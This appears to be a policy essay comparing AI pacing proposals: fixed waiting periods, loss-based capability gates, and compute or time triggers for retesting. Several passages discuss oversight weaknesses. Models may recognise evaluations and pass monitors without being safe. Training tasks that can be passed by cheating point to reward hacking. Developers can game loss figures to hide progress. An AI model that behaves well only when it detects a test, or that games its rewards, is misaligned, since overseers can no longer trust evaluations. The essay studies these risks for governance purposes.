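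People and institutions outside the bubble could use some of the time inside it by letting AI assistants do the checking. AIs could read every transcript within minutes, and a person might have to look at only the worst cases. But the assistants, with ten years to think, would be the same kind of system they are checking. If they are trustworthy, a four-month takeoff could leave plenty of chances to correct mistakes. If they aren't, they would have ten years to find ways around human checkers who have only four months.

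## Do current plans to pace AI limit time, capability steps or unmet milestones?

It would be bad to have to find out during a four-month takeoff whether AI checkers are trustworthy. In autumn 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published ideas for avoiding that situation by pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up.

Proposals for pacing AI place different requirements on developers. A *rate limit* makes developers wait a set time, whatever they learn in the meantime. A *milestone gate* bars them from exceeding some level of capability until they reach a safety goal, however long that takes. A *mixed trigger* makes them test their models again once capability has risen by a set amount or a set time has passed.

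### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as some banks have regulators working inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because coordination between competitors can be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

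None of these steps sets a pace for AI development. Embedded evaluators wouldn't slow it down, but they could help detect problems sooner, and detection is usually the longest stage of correcting them. They could also check whether a company was keeping to a limit.

Eleven weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both releases and training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The fifth is a gate that, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), would block models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

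Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to distinguish ordinary uses of AI in AI research, such as writing code to filter data, from models that build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

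A wait of fixed length has more effect when progress is faster. The AIs doing the research are always at least 60 to 90 days older than the best ones. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, they are about half to four fifths of a doubling behind. If it doubles every month, they are two to three doublings behind.

If the pace depends only on how capable the AIs doing the research are, the accelerating curve from earlier, in which each doubling takes 80% as long as the last, fits infinitely many doublings into 60 months. With a three-month wait, it fits fewer than 11, because research in any three-month stretch relies on AIs that existed before it began. If a correction cycle takes a month and a half, the first doubling too short for a full cycle comes near month 62 instead of month 54. The wait therefore allows eight more months and two more doublings before that point, but the doublings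 still keep getting shorter.

### What the waits buy

Lifland reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. They are medians of wide distributions, based on the assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The table converts them into correction cycles, first of six weeks and then of about four days.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay | Cycles gained |
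|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | 2 months | 1.4 / 14 |
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 2.5–3.6 / 25–36 |
| 14-day wait | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | 2 weeks | 0.3 / 3 |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 0.7 / 7 |
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | under 0.1 / under 1 |

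The last three rows are included because Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), saw the gap between the 14 days and Amodei's own 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

Safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait, which may matter more than the delay itself. If the best model is used for correction immediately and for capability research only later, correction speeds up relative to progress, and the number of cycles per doubling rises. This depends on keeping the two kinds of work apart, but an agent that finds out why a training run went wrong helps both.

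A fixed wait ends on schedule even if nobody has found a problem. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took 72 to notice the false police tip. A 14-day wait would have ended long before either discovery, and a 60-day wait would have covered only the first. A 90-day wait would have covered both but left only 18 days to fix the second fault.

The word "significantly" could also weaken the rule. A company that improves its models in many small steps might never train one that is significantly more capable than the last, so the wait would never start. Lifland assumes in his estimates that this won't happen, and he calls that assumption generous.

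The six-week delay to pretraining may do little to postpone dangerous AI, but it may still keep a known fault out of the next model. It looks almost worthless in the table because Anthropic's research continues during it. However, it gives fixes that have to go in at the start of a training run exactly one more six-week cycle to be ready. OpenAI's goblin fix missed the start of GPT-5.5's training, and such a delay might have let it be included.

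Anthropic has used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Many people and AIs can do most of this work in parallel, so it doesn't amount to 18,000 rounds of learning about one fault. Parekh reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, with over 100 more to follow, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The halt on releases is a gate, since it ends when the filters are good enough.

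### Is a speed limit too little?

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He believes that making the risk very small takes many years. If so, a slowdown within one country can't be enough, because America's lead over China is much shorter. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

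In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's premise that competent work and moderate caution will bring the risk down to an acceptable level, which he says Amodei asserts more than he argues for. Amodei also defends Anthropic's position at the front by saying that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz answers that it pulls them towards superintelligence too, and that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that good practices spread anyway, because job candidates tell other companies why they chose Anthropic.

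The expected benefit of a delay depends on which faults remain. Two or three extra research cycles could be enough to fix a fault that researchers can see and reproduce, but they would do almost nothing for one that can't be fixed without a new concept. Lifland's argument depends on faults of the second kind.

### Pachocki's common limits

A gate keeps developers from advancing until a particular lesson has been learned, however long that takes. Pachocki made the best-known proposal of this kind when he published OpenAI's loss figures. Developers would commit to common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

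Pachocki expects transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current ways of auditing alignment to get worse and models to get better at noticing tests. A gate set at a loss just above that range would therefore require developers to replace their monitors before the old ones stop working.

At the rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI's models since February 2026, loss crosses the window in about 47 days, barely more than one six-week cycle. At the rate before February, it would have taken eleven months, or about eight cycles. Without a gate, developers would learn what models in this window can do at about the time their models left it.

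With a gate, developers get as many research cycles as the milestone requires, whether a new kind of monitor takes three or thirty. A waiting period can't guarantee this. But a gate works only if its measure tracks capability and nobody can fake the milestone.

OpenAI staff said soon after publication that the company was not making a specific proposal, but Sam Altman quoted the key paragraph approvingly and hopes the field will agree on common limits.

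### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December, welcoming the data and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool. But according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, he thinks it tends to set only a lower bound on a model's capability. A model with a low loss is at least fairly strong, but one with a higher loss may be stronger still.

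The first of the three drawbacks he lists follows from this. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, and score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than those three OpenAI models, about 0.876, but scores only 137. So a minimum allowed loss set between 0.876 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

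The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the pace of Anthropic's models before Mythos Preview. A gate that measured only loss would have allowed that whole gain without requiring anyone to learn anything along the way.

The second drawback he raises is that developers can make the number look worse without making the model weaker. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives his example of changing the training method and says he thinks evading a limit this way would cost almost nothing.

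The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. That fits its experiment with 80 training tasks a model could pass by cheating. Lorica reports that Anthropic also argues companies could use the time under a cap to look for better training methods.

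Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. He wants companies to track the overall capability of finished models, using a score such as the Epoch index. They would also test directly whether models can evade monitors, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. He would combine all this with Amodei's waiting period.

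His proposal covers more of what matters, but each of the new measures has a weakness. The Epoch index has no true zero, and its scale has already changed once. Models may behave well in a test of whether they evade monitors if they recognise that it is a test. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up is too wide to establish whether the company had reached a limit set at a doubling of pace.

A few days before the reply, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic disliked loss as a measure but had not named a concrete alternative. Anthropic has now named three, but agreeing on a threshold will be much harder for three measures than for one.

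### Whose tokens?

Loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. The same uncertainty about a sentence is then spread over more tokens, which lowers the loss per token and makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

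If Anthropic used 20% more tokens for the same text, its model would have a loss of 0.70 when it predicted that text as well as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.84. OpenAI's models need almost eleven months to get from 0.84 to 0.70 at their current pace. A limit of 0.70 would therefore stop Anthropic almost eleven months of progress earlier than OpenAI, for a reason unrelated to safety.

Companies can easily make their loss figures comparable by adding up the loss over the same passage and dividing by its number of characters. OpenAI's staff replied that adjusting for the difference isn't hard, and the AI Futures Project's researchers think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of texts. Davidmanheim's remaining objection is that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule is unfair.

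Mowshowitz raised the same problem, and also objected that loss misses at least half the picture because it measures only pretraining. He still finds loss highly useful, and thinks it doesn't matter at first if nobody can compare companies, because the path of loss within one family of models is more informative. That path would be enough for a rule that limits how far each company's loss may fall in a year. But that rule would be a rate limit, and a common gate needs loss levels that mean the same thing at every company.

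### How to fail a test on purpose

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming the measure. A company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite, and the model would comply with any cap.

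An auditor would notice that, but there are subtler ways to hide progress. Suppose a model multiplies all its probabilities by 0.94 and puts the remaining 6% on gibberish. Its loss rises by about 0.06 (−ln 0.94 ≈ 0.062), so a model with a loss of 0.70 appears to have a loss of 0.76. That hides more than four months of progress at OpenAI's current pace. The model still ranks every sensible word in the same order, and a programmer can undo the change with one line of code.

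Loss can be misleading even when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model can be more accurate than another and still have a worse loss, if it is too confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model choosing between two options is right nine times in ten and always gives its choice a probability of 99.9%. Its rare mistakes raise its average loss to 0.69. A model that is right only seven times in ten, but gives its choice 75%, has a loss of 0.62. A cap that blocks models with a loss below 0.65 would stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one. Pretraining usually teaches models to give realistic probabilities, so a gap this large is unlikely to arise by accident, but a company that wanted a poor score could train for it.

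Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to give the model extra training to bring out anything the company has hidden. They admit it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once for good reasons, which would change what its loss means.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman said that loss is easy to game and preferred limiting the research itself. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game. Both agree that limiting pretraining alone can't be enough, and Davidmanheim would first stop all training until everyone has agreed on rules.

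### Who decides that the milestone has arrived?

A gate can also fail when it's time to decide whether to resume. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, a gate that required strong evidence would stay shut indefinitely, while a laxer one would let work resume on weak evidence. Companies losing money by waiting would prefer the laxer gate, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki named no one to judge the evidence.

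His example of a milestone shows how hard it could be to judge whether one has been met. A company might build a new monitor, test it on models that misbehave in known ways and find that it catches nearly all of them. The model being held back until the milestone is met may recognise those tests, so it could pass the monitor without being safe. Pachocki himself forecasts that models will get better at recognising tests as loss falls.

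Lifland makes a similar point about the government's power to block models under Amodei's plan. He thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but he still prefers the government's judgment to the companies'. A 90-day wait requires much less judgment because its length is fixed.

A gate can also build up an overhang of methods that researchers have invented but not yet used, as a ban on large training runs can. If a company broke the limit or somebody stole those methods, capabilities would jump, and people would have to rely on a new monitor that no one had tried on the models in between.

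Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think the benefit of extra serial time could outweigh the harm from the overhang, and that the limit might stay in place or rise only gradually. Gaming would probably be noticed, and the standard could then be improved. Reinforcement learning would get around the limit, but they consider an incomplete limit no worse than none. They warn, however, that reinforcement learning might be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

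### Limiting the research

Lifland and Stein-Perlman both prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap slows the discovery of new methods, so fewer of them pile up unused. Chips would instead pile up or go to other work, and a company could switch them back to capability research when the cap ended. Waiting periods also create an overhang, because a company already has strong models that it can't yet use.

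Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, where progress depends on labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, halving the computing power for capability research cuts its pace to about 73%. If all of progress slowed that much, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.9 months, and the number of six-week cycles in each doubling would rise from 2.6 to 3.6. The number could rise further if the company gave the freed chips to alignment experiments, which might shorten the cycles. But the formula also implies that increasing labor by about three quarters would bring the pace back to where it was, so the cap on computing power would have to keep falling as AI labor grew.

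### Testing again after every fourfold increase

The companies' safety policies once used a mix of triggers for testing models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from later training and better tools. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the adjustments developers make to a model after pretraining.

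| Early policy | Compute trigger | Reached at tenfold growth a year | Reached at ten doublings in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 times | 3.6 months | 12 days |
| Anthropic | 4 times | 7.2 months | 24 days |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 9.3 months | 31 days |

The Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies call for new tests after three months or after a set increase in compute. At the recent pace of progress, the three-month trigger comes first. In a compressed takeoff, the compute trigger comes first, so tests become more frequent. Together, the two triggers limit how much time passes and how much stronger a model can become between tests.

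The three-month clock also prompts tests when effective compute fails to capture progress. One way to estimate effective compute is to work out how much ordinary computing power would have produced the same pretraining loss. By that method there was almost no increase between GPT-4o and o3, so a fourfold trigger would not have required any tests in that period, while a three-month clock would have required several.

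Total training compute is a worse trigger. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so the total was a reasonable guide to capability. Companies now get much of their capability gains from reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, which trains one model on another's output. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, the threshold in the Biden administration's now defunct executive order on AI. That threshold would have missed them, including some that advanced the frontier.

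Later revisions loosened the triggers for testing. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but extended the time trigger to six months' worth of improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the twofold rule and tied testing mainly to new frontier models and to updates with unexpectedly large gains. Amodei's first principle for a law is also tied to events, the start of training and the start of internal use. Rules tied to events are simpler to follow because everyone knows when a training run begins. But the company chooses when to start a run and how far apart its models are, so these rules limit neither the time nor the capability step between tests.

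Frequent tests also don't guarantee frequent corrections. If capability doubled ten times in four months, a fourfold trigger would call for a test every 24 days. With six-week research cycles, the second test would come due before researchers had fixed the fault found by the first, and the model would have the same fault at four times the effective compute. To prevent that, the policy would have to stop training until the fault was fixed, which would turn the trigger into a gate.
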